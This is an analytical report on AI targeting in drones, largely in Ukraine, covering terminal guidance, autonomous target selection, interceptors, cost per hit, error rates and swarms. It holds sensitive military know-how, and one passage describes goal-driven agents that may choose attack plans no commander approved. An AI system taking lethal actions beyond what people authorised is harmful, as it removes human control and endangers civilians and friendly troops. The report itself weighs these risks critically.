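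Manufacturers have long advertised their systems' ability to hit moving targets. CSIS describes VGI-9, a widely used targeting system, as able to strike vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h. But Bohdan, a drone pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanised Brigade whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press in mid-2025 that it was "still raw, unfinished tech". It struggled with targets such as a vehicle driving over uneven ground. Such a vehicle bounces, turns and throws up dust, which changes its image from frame to frame and can break the lock.

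Heorhii Volkov's unit used AI targeting against a vehicle hidden in a tree line in Kharkiv Oblast, but only after another drone had hit it. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who used to chair Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre-optic drones had proved far more effective than AI targeting, which often failed in unusual situations.

Some of the bad experiences came from particular products. Viktor Sakharchuk, the head of Twist Robotics, dates the first large-scale use of AI-guided drones in Ukraine to March 2024. He says interest had collapsed by June because a company had sold cheap kits without training, units had set them up badly, and soldiers had concluded that guidance in general didn't work. Sakharchuk sells a competing product, but his account is a good reason to expect hit rates to vary between modules.

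The complaints are now more than a year old, and the technology has improved. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) argues that AI guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem that disillusioned Jajcay. AI guidance spread to FPV drones in 2025 and to fixed-wing drones in 2026, which began hitting Russian supply convoys far behind the front that spring. The defence ministry's September trial shows that current products can hit a moving vehicle on a test range, but passing the trial does not establish how often they hit.

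Other recent evidence is weaker. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, citing Reuters, reports that a pilot with the call sign Mex credited AI guidance with a hit on what looked like a Russian tank about 20 km away. UNITED24 Media cites a Forces News figure that guidance can make inexperienced pilots up to four times more effective. That figure fits CSIS's finding that less skilled pilots have the most to gain, but it may come from the same manufacturers.

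Some of the best independent observations come from an American test of a drone built to intercept other drones. Janes' *Bumblebee V2 UAS incorporates upgrades for air-to-air intercepts* (2026) describes a demonstration at Fort Benning, Georgia, where a reporter watched the video feed. In one low-altitude attack the Bumblebee locked on to its target and then lost it. In a handful of others it flew close, missed and hit on a later attempt. An operator explained that the software had more trouble picking out a drone against trees than against blue sky. Sergeant Major Kellen Rowley, an adviser to the task force running the test, reported "marked improvement" but said the technology was "definitely not there yet". The test shows that locks still fail in good conditions with experienced operators. It is weak evidence of the hit rate in ground attacks, because a small flying target is harder to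 hit than a lorry.

### The Bumblebee

The Bumblebee is a quadcopter from Perennial Autonomy, a venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt that has also operated as White Stork, Project Eagle and Swift Beat. Chivers, who spent 18 months reporting on Ukraine's AI drones, obtained a sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee. According to DroneXL, the pamphlet advertised navigation by camera, terminal guidance, and software that highlights soldiers, bunkers and vehicles before the pilot has noticed them. By spring 2025, Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions, including a January 2025 attack that stopped a Russian supply lorry behind the front.

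Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, another summary of the investigation, reports that a Bumblebee will still attack if its pilot loses contact after pointing it at a target. Schmidt's engineers told the Ukrainians that a person had to designate the target first. A Russian technical centre that examined a downed Bumblebee in April 2025 concluded that it could fly complex routes in "total radio silence", without a pilot. That conclusion doesn't show that the drone chose what to attack.

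Rozouvan (2026) cites a source close to Perennial Autonomy as saying that tens of thousands of the company's Bumblebee V1 drones are in Ukraine. According to this source, the AI identifies targets "which the human operator then chooses from", and the company does not support fully autonomous target selection. But in March 2026, soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade described a drone that can pick out a particular target from a database, lock on and guide itself to impact. According to LB.ua's summary of their account, it can work with or without a pilot.

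The two descriptions may be compatible. "Without a pilot" could mean only that the drone finishes its attack alone after someone has chosen the target, which the company's source would accept. It could also mean that the drone finds and chooses the target itself. The first reading is safer because neither account describes a Bumblebee attacking a target that nobody had chosen. The company has an interest in stressing human control, and soldiers may describe a drone's abilities loosely.

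Even by the company's account, the software does much of the choosing, because the pilot picks from objects it has marked and might not have noticed them otherwise. A speaker in an October 2026 Radio Svoboda report on Ukraine's military use of AI praised this kind of help, saying that the AI detects a target from a kilometre away and draws a box around it when the pilot may not even see it. Pilots who can't make out the object themselves must rely on the software's label being correct.

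The American version is moving in the same direction. In April 2026, *Joint Interagency Task Force 401, paratroopers test new counter-UAS* (Scher, 2026) reported that the Bumblebee was being developed to add "autonomous target identification" and the ability to intercept other aircraft. Identification still leaves the decision to strike to a person. But a drone that can find targets, rank them by confidence score and steer itself into one needs very little new software to attack the top-ranked target without waiting for that decision.

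## Why militaries want to join the functions

Militaries have several reasons to automate the pilot's choice of target along with the other steps, but most of these are reasons to automate a different step, and a few concern problems that can be solved without autonomy.

### Jamming before and after lock-on

A drone that loses its data link after lock-on needs only terminal guidance, because the pilot has already chosen the target. If the link drops on the way, the drone needs to navigate across the jammed zone, and the pilot can take over again on the far side. Jamming stops the pilot from choosing a target only if it covers the target area before anyone has found a target there. The drone can then turn back, hit a place that a planner chose beforehand, or select a target itself.

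Fixed targets don't require machine selection, even in a fully jammed area. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas, told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that AI targeting works best 40 to 120 km away, against fixed and valuable targets such as radars, jamming stations and air defences. A planner can pick these from reconnaissance images and give the drone their position and appearance. This is much harder with a gun that moves every hour, so the jamming argument for machine selection is strongest for mobile targets in heavily jammed areas.

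Both sides are preparing for such conditions. Max Makarchuk of Brave1 said in the same article that developers were already planning for front-line drones with no connection to their pilots. Bondar writes that electronic warfare, the loss of satellite navigation and heavy losses pushed Russia towards drones such as the V2U, which has no link to an operator.

### Ways to keep the pilot connected

An army can also protect the pilot's link to the drone instead of replacing the pilot. Russia began using fibre-optic drones in 2024 and, according to Euromaidan Press, used them to retake most of the territory Ukraine had seized in Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine has since adopted them widely. This is good evidence that jamming alone doesn't force an army to let machines choose targets.

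| Alternative | What it offers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | No radio signal to jam | Range ends with the cable, which adds weight and cost and can snag |
| Relay drone | A shorter radio path, and a way around hills | It must stay in the air, and its loss can cut off every drone it serves |
| More resistant radio | Works through some kinds of jamming | The enemy adapts, and the jammer is usually closer to the drone |
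| Piloting over a network | The pilot can sit far from the front | The last stretch usually still depends on radio |

A drone on a 10 km cable cannot reach a target 40 km away, so longer strikes need radio or autonomy. Radio is at a disadvantage near the target because a jammer there can be much closer to the drone than the pilot is. If the pilot's transmitter is 10 km from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 200 m from it, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 2,500 times as strongly as the pilot's, because signal strength falls with the square of the distance when nothing is in the way. If the radio hops between 100 frequencies and the jammer has to spread its power over all of them, the jammer's signal is still 25 times as strong on each. A relay drone 1 km from the attack drone would bring the same improvement as the hopping, but it would have to stay close to the enemy.

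Engineers keep improving dr, radios to resist jamming. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* reports that a newer version of the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone, probably carries software-defined radios that make it harder to jam. Software can change how these radios transmit without hardware changes. A soldier in a Ukrainian assault unit's workshop told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that modifying drones for different frequencies was part of the job. Each change helps only until the enemy learns to jam the new frequency.

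Russia has also added radio links to drones that can reach a fixed target without them, evidently because it still finds a human operator useful enough to justify the cost of the radio. Its jet-powered Shaheds often carry radio-control modules that let an operator change the route in flight, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026). Some Shaheds use mesh radios, which let each drone relay signals for the others. Safronov (2026) reported in November, in *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications*, that Ukraine had responded by setting up a large jamming system in Kyiv.

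### Too few pilots, and attacks on them

Estimates of Russia's manpower advantage over Ukraine are typically about three to one, the Kyiv Independent writes. Skilled pilots are especially scarce, and Rubicon, a Russian drone-warfare centre, prioritises killing Ukrainian operators, according to Euromaidan Press.

A shortage of skilled pilots pushes armies to automate recognition and the final approach, because spotting a hidden vehicle and hitting a moving one both take practice. A novice who only has to mark a lorry needs less training than one who has to steer the drone into it. Neither kind of automation requires the software to choose the target. A shortage of pilots of any skill level pushes armies to automate more, because a pilot who has to watch the video until lock-on is busy for the whole flight.

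Attacks on pilots are mainly a reason to move them away from the front. Autonomous navigation lets crews launch from farther back, but so does piloting over a network. According to Quwa's *Ukrainian Defence News*, the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall says pilots can fly its JetKiller interceptor from anywhere on its control network, with AI guidance for the last part of the flight. Janes reports that another interceptor, General Cherry's Bullet, can now be launched by remote control and may be tested from an unmanned boat.

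A drone that chooses its own targets still needs people to carry, arm and launch it. Full autonomy would therefore save fewer soldiers than one might expect from the number of pilots.

### One person directing many drones

People struggle to fly more than about five drones at once, while AI could control hundreds, according to Euromaidan Press. Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law told Kyiv Independent that full autonomy could multiply Ukraine's FPV forces "by a factor of 100".

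Militaries that want to direct many drones at once turn first to automatic navigation and a way to divide targets among the drones. By mid-2025, Ukrainian forces had flown more than a hundred missions with software from Swarmer, which lets a group of drones determine which strikes first and adjust if one fails. A person can still choose the targets for such a group, as in Auterion's five-drone demonstration. This becomes impractical when dozens of drones search different places at the same time, because each may find something that needs a decision. The commander then has to slow the drones down, add people or let the software select targets.

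The main objection is that a group of drones with the same software can repeat the same mistake. If 100 drones used the recognition software from the earlier invented example and each attacked the first object it reported, about 53 would hit something other than a military vehicle. A hundred pilots would also make mistakes, but they wouldn't all mistake the same kind of tractor for a tank. Azhnyuk, though an enthusiast, said one-off demonstrations of full autonomy were already possible but mass deployment was still a long way off.

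### Interceptor drones

Interceptor drones destroy other drones in the air, usually by ramming them or exploding nearby. They have become one of Ukraine's main defences against the Shahed. In January 2026, Ukraine destroyed a record 1,704 Shaheds, 70 percent of them with interceptors, according to DroneXL (2026), which cites The Economist.

The case for autonomy is stronger in air defence than in attacks on the ground. The incoming target is usually unmanned, so destroying it kills nobody aboard. It is also easier to pick out against the sky than a lorry is in a village. Defenders have very little time to react.

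Air defenders now have even less time to react, because Russia is switching to jet-powered drones. Ukrainian air defences recorded about 180 of these in all of 2025 and roughly 1,400 in the first half of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*. Russia then fired about 800 in four days at the end of August. A propeller-driven Shahed flies at up to 185 km/h, and the newest jet models at up to 600 km/h. At these speeds, the older drone covers 1.5 km during a 30-second delay and the newer one covers 5 km.

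*Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that faster drones can leave Ukraine's mobile gun crews as little as six seconds to react, down from about a minute. Six seconds is presumably a worst case in which the crew also detects the drone late, since a drone about three times as fast would otherwise leave about 19 seconds. Colonel Oleksandr Saienko, a former brigade commander, told Euromaidan Press that operators will have less and less time "until automation becomes a requirement".

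Defenders want to automate detection, classification, the assignment of an interceptor to each target, and the final approach because they have little time to react. When they meet head-on, an interceptor flying at 300 km/h and a jet flying at 500 km/h cover the last kilometre between them in 4.5 seconds. If the video reaches the pilot half a second late, the two are already about 110 m closer than they appear. Newer Shaheds also make evasive manoeuvres, and onboard software can react to these without waiting for a signal to travel to the pilot and back.

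Ukraine has tested an interceptor that automates 95 percent of an engagement, from launch to the destruction of the Shahed drone, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*. An operator still makes the most important decision, which is selecting the target. The interceptor guides itself only after that, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line*.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that needs people only at the last step. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that people are needed there "for now" and that Kokhanovskyy wants Ukraine to change its rules against fully autonomous targeting. Those rules require a person to verify the target in the final stage of an interception, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*.

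Human approval, the last step, could become the bottleneck. If all 64 interceptors needed approval at once and one person took five seconds over each, the last would wait more than five minutes. A jet drone flying at 500 km/h covers 44 km in that time. Several people could share the work, or one person could approve the whole group, but then nobody would have checked each target individually.

The German company Helsing is aiming for a still larger scale with its Contra air defense system. Contra combines data from many sensors and selects targets to intercept on its own, under human oversight. Helsing says the system can handle hundreds or thousands of drones and missiles at once. The company has signed a contract to supply it, but its two new interceptors were still in testing in October, according to Safronov's *Helsing Developed the Contra Autonomous AI-Controlled Air Defense System*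 (2026).

Faster decisions don't help if the interceptor is too slow. bne IntelliNews' *Russia's jet-powered drones outpace Ukraine's interceptors* puts the interceptors' top speed at around 300 km/h, too slow to catch a jet-powered drone at full speed from behind. They can sometimes meet one head-on, or catch one that has slowed down to save fuel. Militarnyi's *Interceptor Drones Already Shooting Down Jet-Powered Drones* counted ten jets among 1,257 published interceptions of Shahed-type drones, before the surge of summer 2026. In Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*, an engineer on a Ukrainian interceptor programme described the jets as a problem that engineering can solve. The engineer's team already had faster prototypes that cost little more than current models.

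Simple interceptors also worked well for Ukraine, which at its peak stopped about 95 percent of the older drones with help from guns and other defences. The Sting, which costs $2,000 to $2,500, was leading more expensive semi-autonomous rivals in early 2026, according to DroneXL. In Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s drone hunters can’t keep up with Russia’s fastest drones*, a Ukrainian source warns that almost all Shaheds can get through in cloud, fog or rain, and that even interceptors with guidance may not find them.

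An interceptor can still kill people by mistake, by hitting a friendly helicopter or bringing its target down on a house. Ukraine's new jet interceptor, the Alexa Spatium, can also attack helicopters and ground targets, according to the country's defence ministry. If its makers let it choose targets for air defence, they would need a reliable way to turn this off when the crew used it for anything else. It can return to its launch point if it finds no target, Hromadske reports. This makes caution easier, because a drone that passes up a doubtful target can be used again.

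### Cost per target

Cost is a strong argument for terminal guidance but a weak one for letting machines select targets. In the table below, the first price is typical of a Ukrainian attack drone, and the second adds the $150 that Makarchuk estimated for simple AI targeting. The hit rates are within the ranges reported to CSIS. The extra $500 for a better camera and computer is invented.

| Drone | Price | Chance of a hit | Cost per hit |
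|---|---|---|---|
| Flown by hand | $500 | 20% | $2,500 |
| With terminal guidance | $650 | 70% | about $930 |
| With its own search and selection | $1,150 | 70% | about $1,640 |

Terminal guidance would pay for itself even if it raised the hit rate only from 20 to 26 percent. The fully autonomous drone would cost more per hit than the guided one even if it never missed, so it would need some other advantage, such as saving pilots or reaching targets that a pilot can't see. If jamming before lock-on halved the guided drone's hit rate to 35 percent, its cost per hit would rise to about $1,860, and the autonomous drone would be cheaper per hit at any hit rate above 62 percent.

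The calculation leaves out pilots' pay and training, and computers will get cheaper. It also leaves out the consequences of hitting the wrong target. Crews seem to reason similarly. When an attachment is expensive, they often prefer to buy another drone, according to Euromaidan Press.

### Fear that the enemy will get there first

Competition pushes militaries to automate the whole sequence. In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Gerald Mako argues that the first state to make fully autonomous strikes normal will reset expectations for everyone else. If one side fields swarms that attack without approval, others will feel they must automate their defences, and the two systems could escalate a crisis faster than people can calm it. Mako also warns that commanders may treat removing the human as a practical necessity before their governments have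 decided to allow it. A software update can give many drones at once the ability to attack without approval.

Ukraine fears for its survival. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". His prediction is plausible, but it doesn't show that full autonomy would save such a country.

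Other things may matter more in the race. Ukraine's defence AI chief expects the advantage to go to the system that has more data, understands it better and "proposes solutions", Hunder (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*. Such a system can leave the decision to a person. Saienko expects the winner to be whoever best connects reconnaissance with strikes, resists jamming and produces at scale. Russia's success with fibre-optic cable fits this view, since it came from mass-producing a simple way to keep pilots connected. Mako suggests that the United States could rely on teams of humans and machines, which would preserve human control and make it easier to fight alongside allies, though perhaps more slowly.

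### What holds developers back

A small attack drone can carry only limited weight and supply limited power, so a more capable computer leaves less room for explosives, sensors or battery. Cameras are another constraint. "Jack", the National Guard programmer, told Euromaidan Press that cameras matter as much as software and that good thermal sensors are expensive.

Soldiers on both sides worry about friendly fire. Kateryna Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that Ukrainian software could tell a tank from a person but couldn't reliably tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Much of the footage available for training came from cheap analogue cameras. Shipovich said that crews generally avoid AI targeting at the front for fear of hitting their own side. The danger of friendly fire falls with distance from the front, but the danger to civilians can rise as drones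 reach inhabited towns. Letting machines select targets is therefore easiest to justify in areas with neither friendly troops nor civilians, and an army needs good intelligence to identify those areas.

The functions are also hard to combine. "Walrus", a mathematician who develops drones for the National Guard, expects the biggest challenge to be building a complete control system that interprets the video, keeps track of where the drone has been and steers it. A mistake in one part can cause errors in the next. For example, a navigation error can shift the area the drone searches.

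Some developers reject full autonomy as a goal. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of Sine Engineering, which makes guidance modules and software for drones, told Kyiv Independent, "We’re not going along the route of that full autonomy." He pointed out that Tesla had spent ten years and enormous resources on self-driving cars without making one that people could fully trust. The comparison doesn't fully hold, because a car has to be safe on almost every journey, while an attack drone that fails half the time can still be useful to an army. It does hold for attacks on the wrong people, because a drone that makes that error half the time is not acceptable.

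### The 2027 deadline and other forecasts

In 2025 Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, predicted that by 2027 human involvement would be "fully or partially removed" from the control of weapons and decisions about targets. He warned that Ukraine had to master the technology by then. A forecast that includes partial removal is hard to get wrong, since terminal guidance already removes part of the pilot's control.

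Other forecasts are easier to test. Walrus said, apparently in early 2026, that both sides could already build fully autonomous drones but rarely used them, and expected their use to increase within 18 months. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons-technology expert at the University of Notre Dame, considers a battlefield with hundreds to thousands of such drones plausible within the next few years (*Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe, 2026). In autumn 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky warned of a real likelihood that AI would be making battlefield decisions the following year, RBC-Ukraine reports.

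Fully autonomous weapons are probably no longer hypothetical. In March 2025 CSIS still called fully autonomous warfare an aspiration, and more than a dozen people interviewed by Euromaidan Press agreed that such weapons did not yet exist. In April 2026, however, Bondar concluded that Russia had probably used one in combat. Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove that AI chose the final target in the July strike in Zaporizhzhia, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites The New York Times.

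In October 2026 a Ukrainian arms-industry association told RBC-Ukraine that most combat systems still left the final decision to fire to a commander or operator. Terminal guidance spread quickly that year, but machine selection of targets may not spread as fast, because it has higher costs and its failures have more serious consequences.

Russian operators have begun to hand whole weapons-development workflows to AI agents, according to an Anthropic report described in Poda (2026), *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine*. This could speed up software development, including the work of joining the functions, which Walrus considered the main obstacle, but it won't make thermal cameras cheap or reveal which side a soldier is on. As of December 2026, limited use looks likely to rise during 2027, especially against drones in the air and in heavily jammed areas. The prediction that machines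 will make most targeting decisions by the end of that year has much less support.

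## How one platform carries out the whole sequence

On a semi-autonomous drone, recognition software draws a box around an object on a screen, and the pilot flips a switch to start terminal guidance. A developer joins these steps by replacing the pilot's switch with a rule that makes the program lock on to an object if it has a permitted label and a high enough confidence score. The score, which previously helped the pilot decide whether to attack, now triggers the attack.

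A pilot in doubt could check the map, ask another crew or wait. Software makes such checks only if a developer planned for them and the drone has the information they require. Joining navigation, targeting and strike also removes the pause in which somebody might notice a mistake. Even a rule requiring 20 matching frames in a row takes only two-thirds of a second at 30 frames a second.

### A flight with no pilot

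Suppose reconnaissance shows that armoured vehicles use a road junction 15 km behind the front, and a commander sends a drone that will have no data link. People have to decide at least four things before launch. The settings here are invented.

| What people set | Setting | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A rectangle of 2 by 3 km around the junction | Who else is there that morning |
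| Time window | 20 minutes from dawn | Whether the vehicles have already left |
| Permitted targets | Tracked armoured vehicles | Whether one is a wreck or an ambulance |
| Response to uncertainty | Look again from another angle; if still in doubt, don't attack | Confident mistakes, which never trigger it |

In transit, the drone follows the planned route using its camera and motion sensors. It starts searching once its estimated position falls inside the rectangle. The detector examines each frame and marks a half-hidden object as a tracked vehicle, but with a middling score. The drone circles to get a clearer view, and the score passes the threshold. If two vehicles qualify, another rule has to pick one, perhaps the nearer or the one with the higher score. The software then locks on and steers in, as it would if a pilot had chosen the target.

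If the time runs out first, the drone returns, lands or crashes in an empty area, as the planner chose. Assessing the damage still takes a second aircraft, so "the whole sequence" usually means everything up to the strike.

Authorisation has moved from the fifth step to before the first. The commander approves a set of conditions, and any vehicle that meets them becomes a target. The information behind those conditions therefore matters more than it does for a piloted drone. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, warn that once communications fail there may be little chance to correct poor intelligence, and that autonomy can speed up its consequences. They want NATO to define how accurate, recent and well verified information must be before it can support an autonomous mission. Ukrainian forces already have working thresholds, but many apply only to one unit or type of mission. Fink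 and Westlake have a commercial interest, since they develop software for Swarmer, which has a partnership with an intelligence supplier. Their warning still holds, because if the reconnaissance in the example is a day old, no onboard software can detect that the army has since opened the junction to refugees.

### A fixed chain or a goal

Euromaidan Press describes two ways to build a drone that carries out the whole sequence. In one, developers connect specialised models in a fixed order. The first processes the video, the second identifies possible targets, and the third works out the steering. In the other, which engineers call agentic, people state the task and the software chooses how to carry it out. The agent may well use the same recognition and steering programs as tools, but it chooses the order of the steps in flight.

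The flight to the junction followed a chain of steps. The same mission could instead be given as a goal, such as "stop armoured vehicles using this junction until seven o'clock". An agent could then search the approach roads, wait above the junction, or block the road by attacking the first lorry in a queue. It may choose a better plan than the planner's, or one that no commander would have approved.

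The best-documented example of the goal-driven design directs a fleet rather than running inside one cheap drone. Scout AI (2026), an American start-up, filmed its Fury system in California running a ground vehicle and several drones from an objective in plain language. Fury drew up a plan, sent it to the commander for approval, and then gave each vehicle its tasks. It reads each vehicle's technical documentation and writes commands in the format that vehicle accepts, so nobody has to rebuild the vehicle's own software. When one drone identified the target vehicle, Fury redirected the others, and it finished with a damage assessment. This account comes from the company's press release, which gives no failure rate. According to the release, Fury adjusts the plan under human supervision when the situation changes, but the release doesn't specify whether the commander must approve the changed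 plan or only the first version.

The Pentagon wants more software of this kind. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and two partners offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's spoken or written intent into tasks for many unmanned vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan wants commanders to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language, and to clearly understand at all times "what the system is doing and why" (DIU, 2026). The programme was still running in November, and the department will publish results only when it ends (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026).

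Donovan's second requirement is much easier to meet with a chain of separate modules. Each module has a defined input and output, so engineers can test it alone and, after a failure, check the record module by module. If the drone hit a tractor, the record shows whether the position was wrong, the detector mislabelled the tractor, or the tracker slipped from a real tank to the tractor. Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline*, which deals with civilian drones, note that most developers of self-driving systems use separate modules, and that easier debugging and safety are among their main reasons.

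Jiang and colleagues stress that testers must check how modules interact, including their timing, as well as testing each one separately. For example, a new detector might be more accurate but take 0.3 seconds longer per frame. The detector and the steering program could each pass their own tests, yet together they would aim at where a lorry was 0.3 seconds ago, which is 5 m behind it at 60 km/h.

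An agent has the same problems, and the order of its steps can also vary from flight to flight. Five possible actions at each of six decision points give 15,625 possible sequences, so a tester can try only a sample. An agent can record a reason for each choice, but even a plausible reason may not be what led to the choice. However, an agent may cope with situations that its developers left out of the chain, such as smoke over half the search area.

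A compromise is to let an agent plan while a small, separate program blocks any lock-on outside the permitted area, time or target types. Engineers can test that program thoroughly because it does so little. It still depends on the position estimate and the labels it receives, so it would stop an agent from carrying out a forbidden plan but not from attacking a tractor that the detector mislabels as a tank.

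### How errors combine

Suppose that navigation succeeds on 90 percent of flights, recognition on 80 percent and the approach on 75 percent, and that each fails independently of the others. These rates are invented. The chance that all three succeed is their product:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54

Three functions that each work most of the time thus complete the mission only 54 percent of the time. Each added step lowers the success rate, and a mission with six steps that are each 90 percent reliable succeeds only 53 percent of the time. A pilot who could correct half of the recognition failures would raise that step's success rate to 90 percent and the whole mission's to 61 percent.

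Failures are rarely independent, though. A cheap drone may use one camera for navigation, recognition and the approach, so fog, darkness or a dirty lens degrades all three at once. In the table, the average rates are the same as before, but one flight in five takes place in fog.

| Weather | Navigation | Recognition | Approach | Whole mission | At least one success from five drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
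| Clear, four flights in five | 100% | 95% | 90% | 86% | Over 99% |
| Fog, one flight in five | 50% | 20% | 15% | 1.5% | 7% |
| All flights | 90% | 80% | 75% | 69% | 81% |

A single drone succeeds 69 percent of the time instead of 54, because the failures are concentrated on the same flights. Five drones with independent failures and a 54 percent success rate would have a 98 percent chance of at least one success, but in the table the chance is only 81 percent. On a foggy day, a commander who sends five drones will most likely lose all five. Multiplying the success rates of separate modules can therefore underestimate one drone's chance of success and overestimate the chance that at least one drone in a group succeeds.

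Failures are also linked when one function gives the next a wrong starting point. For instance, if a navigation error shifts the search to a village, a larger share of the detector's reports are false alarms.

The 54 percent success rate doesn't show what happens on the other 46 percent of flights. A drone that finds nothing costs its owner a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, whereas one that hits a tractor may kill the driver. Suppose that when recognition fails, it usually finds nothing, but on 5 percent of flights it picks the wrong object. Out of 1,000 drones, 540 would hit a proper target, about 34 would hit the wrong thing, and the rest would hit nothing of importance. Now suppose the developer lowers the recognition threshold, and the drone picks a proper target on 85 percent of flights and a wrong one on 12 percent. Proper hits rise to about 574, and wrong hits rise to 81. The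 second version has a higher success rate but hits more than twice as many wrong objects.

In their study of Russian autonomous weapons, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN claim that even if the algorithms have an error of 25 percent, the number of cheap weapons cancels out the drawback. This is roughly true for an attacker who counts only destroyed targets and whose errors are all misses, since four drones would destroy as many targets on average as three perfect ones. But if the errors are attacks on the wrong objects, sending more drones increases the number of such attacks, from 25 with a hundred drones to 250 with a thousand. Fink and Westlake call a system that navigates perfectly but hits the wrong target an operational failure.

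Designers can reduce false lock-ons by requiring two separate checks, such as one with an ordinary camera and one with a thermal camera, but the drone will then miss more real targets. If each check finds 90 percent of real targets and wrongly accepts 2 percent of other objects, and their mistakes are independent, the two together find 81 percent and wrongly accept 0.04 percent. Two programs that analyse the same picture would reduce false lock-ons much less because they would share many of their mistakes. The second camera costs money, adds weight and leads to fewer hits, so a military that pays by the hit has little reason to order it.

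### Autonomy by software update

A drone that marks possible targets for its pilot and finishes the attack after lock-on already has a camera, a computer and a way to steer. The computer receives the pilot's decision as a short message identifying one of the marked targets. A software update can enable the computer to generate that message itself, without requiring any change to the drone's exterior.

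Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN write that the last step to full autonomy no longer depends on hardware or software, because existing products can already carry out every stage. But the Ukrainian developer Walrus expected the complete control system to be the biggest challenge. These views can be reconciled, because a team can connect existing programs well enough for a demonstration but still find it difficult to make them work on most flights, in bad weather and against decoys. Some drones would also need new parts, since a module that only follows a patch of pixels may lack the computing power for recognition, and a cheap analogue camera may show too little detail.

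The Russian V2U shows the limits of judging a drone's autonomy from its hardware. Early examples that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 carried modems for the mobile phone network, but those from October and November had none. A drone without any means of communication cannot receive a person's approval, so the missing modem is good evidence that nobody was in contact with it. It doesn't prove that software chose the target, since a drone can also fly alone to fixed coordinates. Bondar also relies on the onboard computer and on reports of how the drones behaved. The presence of a modem is even weaker evidence of human control, because it shows only that a person could have been in contact. The same drone may attack with or without permission, depending on its software.

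Gerald Mako writes in Small Wars Journal that military institutions set rules for a piece of equipment, buy it and maintain it on the assumption that it will stay much the same. They are poorly prepared for a software update a week later that greatly expands what it can do. A drone that passed Ukraine's September trial did so with one version of its software, so the result is little evidence of how a later version that also selects targets would perform. Such a change may need a new legal review as well as new tests.

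Developers can cheaply retest part of the system by running each new release on sensor data and commands recorded during earlier flights. Jiang and colleagues recommend this to check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. It works well for recognition, because the software's output doesn't change the recorded pictures. It works less well for steering, since a drone that turned left instead of right would have recorded different pictures. To test steering, engineers need a simulator, then the real flight computer connected to a simulated world, then flights in an enclosed space and finally in the open. According to Jiang and colleagues, many commercial drone makers skip the earlier stages because of time pressure or cost and rely on real flights.

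Real flights alone can't show that serious errors are rare. To be 95 percent confident that a drone attacks a wrong object on fewer than one flight in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 flights in realistic surroundings with no such attack. No army will fly 3,000 live tests for every update, or send armed drones over real villages to test them. Most of the evidence has to come from recordings and simulations, and its value is limited by the range of scenes they include.

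Outsiders have even less evidence. An inspector who opens a drone sees a camera and a computer, which would look the same on a semi-autonomous model. According to CSIS, Ukrainian developers encrypt their onboard software to stop Russia from copying it. The encryption would also hinder an inspector. Mako points out that there may be no video or operator's log after an attack, which makes a violation harder to prove and easier to deny. The best record may be a sealed copy of the software version and the mission settings, made before launch and kept on the ground. An investigator could use it to run the same software on similar scenes, but only if the military chose to keep the record and share it.

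### Drones that share information

Journalists often call any large drone attack a swarm. According to LB.ua, however, what makes a swarm is the drones' ability to cooperate, not their number. In *Drone Swarms* (2026), an opinion piece for Militarnyi, Artem Veselov defines a swarm as a group of autonomous systems on a common mission with limited human control. His test is whether the drones can share information, reassign tasks and adapt to losses. By this test, a hundred drones on programmed routes are only a large salvo. Most of Russia's Shahed attacks are also salvos, as Veselov finds no public evidence that the drones divide targets among themselves or reorganise after losses. Ukraine used 117 FPV drones in Operation Spiderweb, but this was not a swarm attack either, because the coordination was planned in advance.

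Several arrangements lie between a salvo and a swarm.

| Arrangement | What the drones share in flight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Salvo or synchronised plan | Nothing | Most Shahed attacks |
| Group control | A common operator's screen and routes that avoid collisions | Ukrainian cargo drones |
| Shared designation | Targets that a person marks in one drone's picture | Auterion's five-drone demonstration |
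| Cooperating group | Positions, losses and changes of task | Swarmer's Styx |

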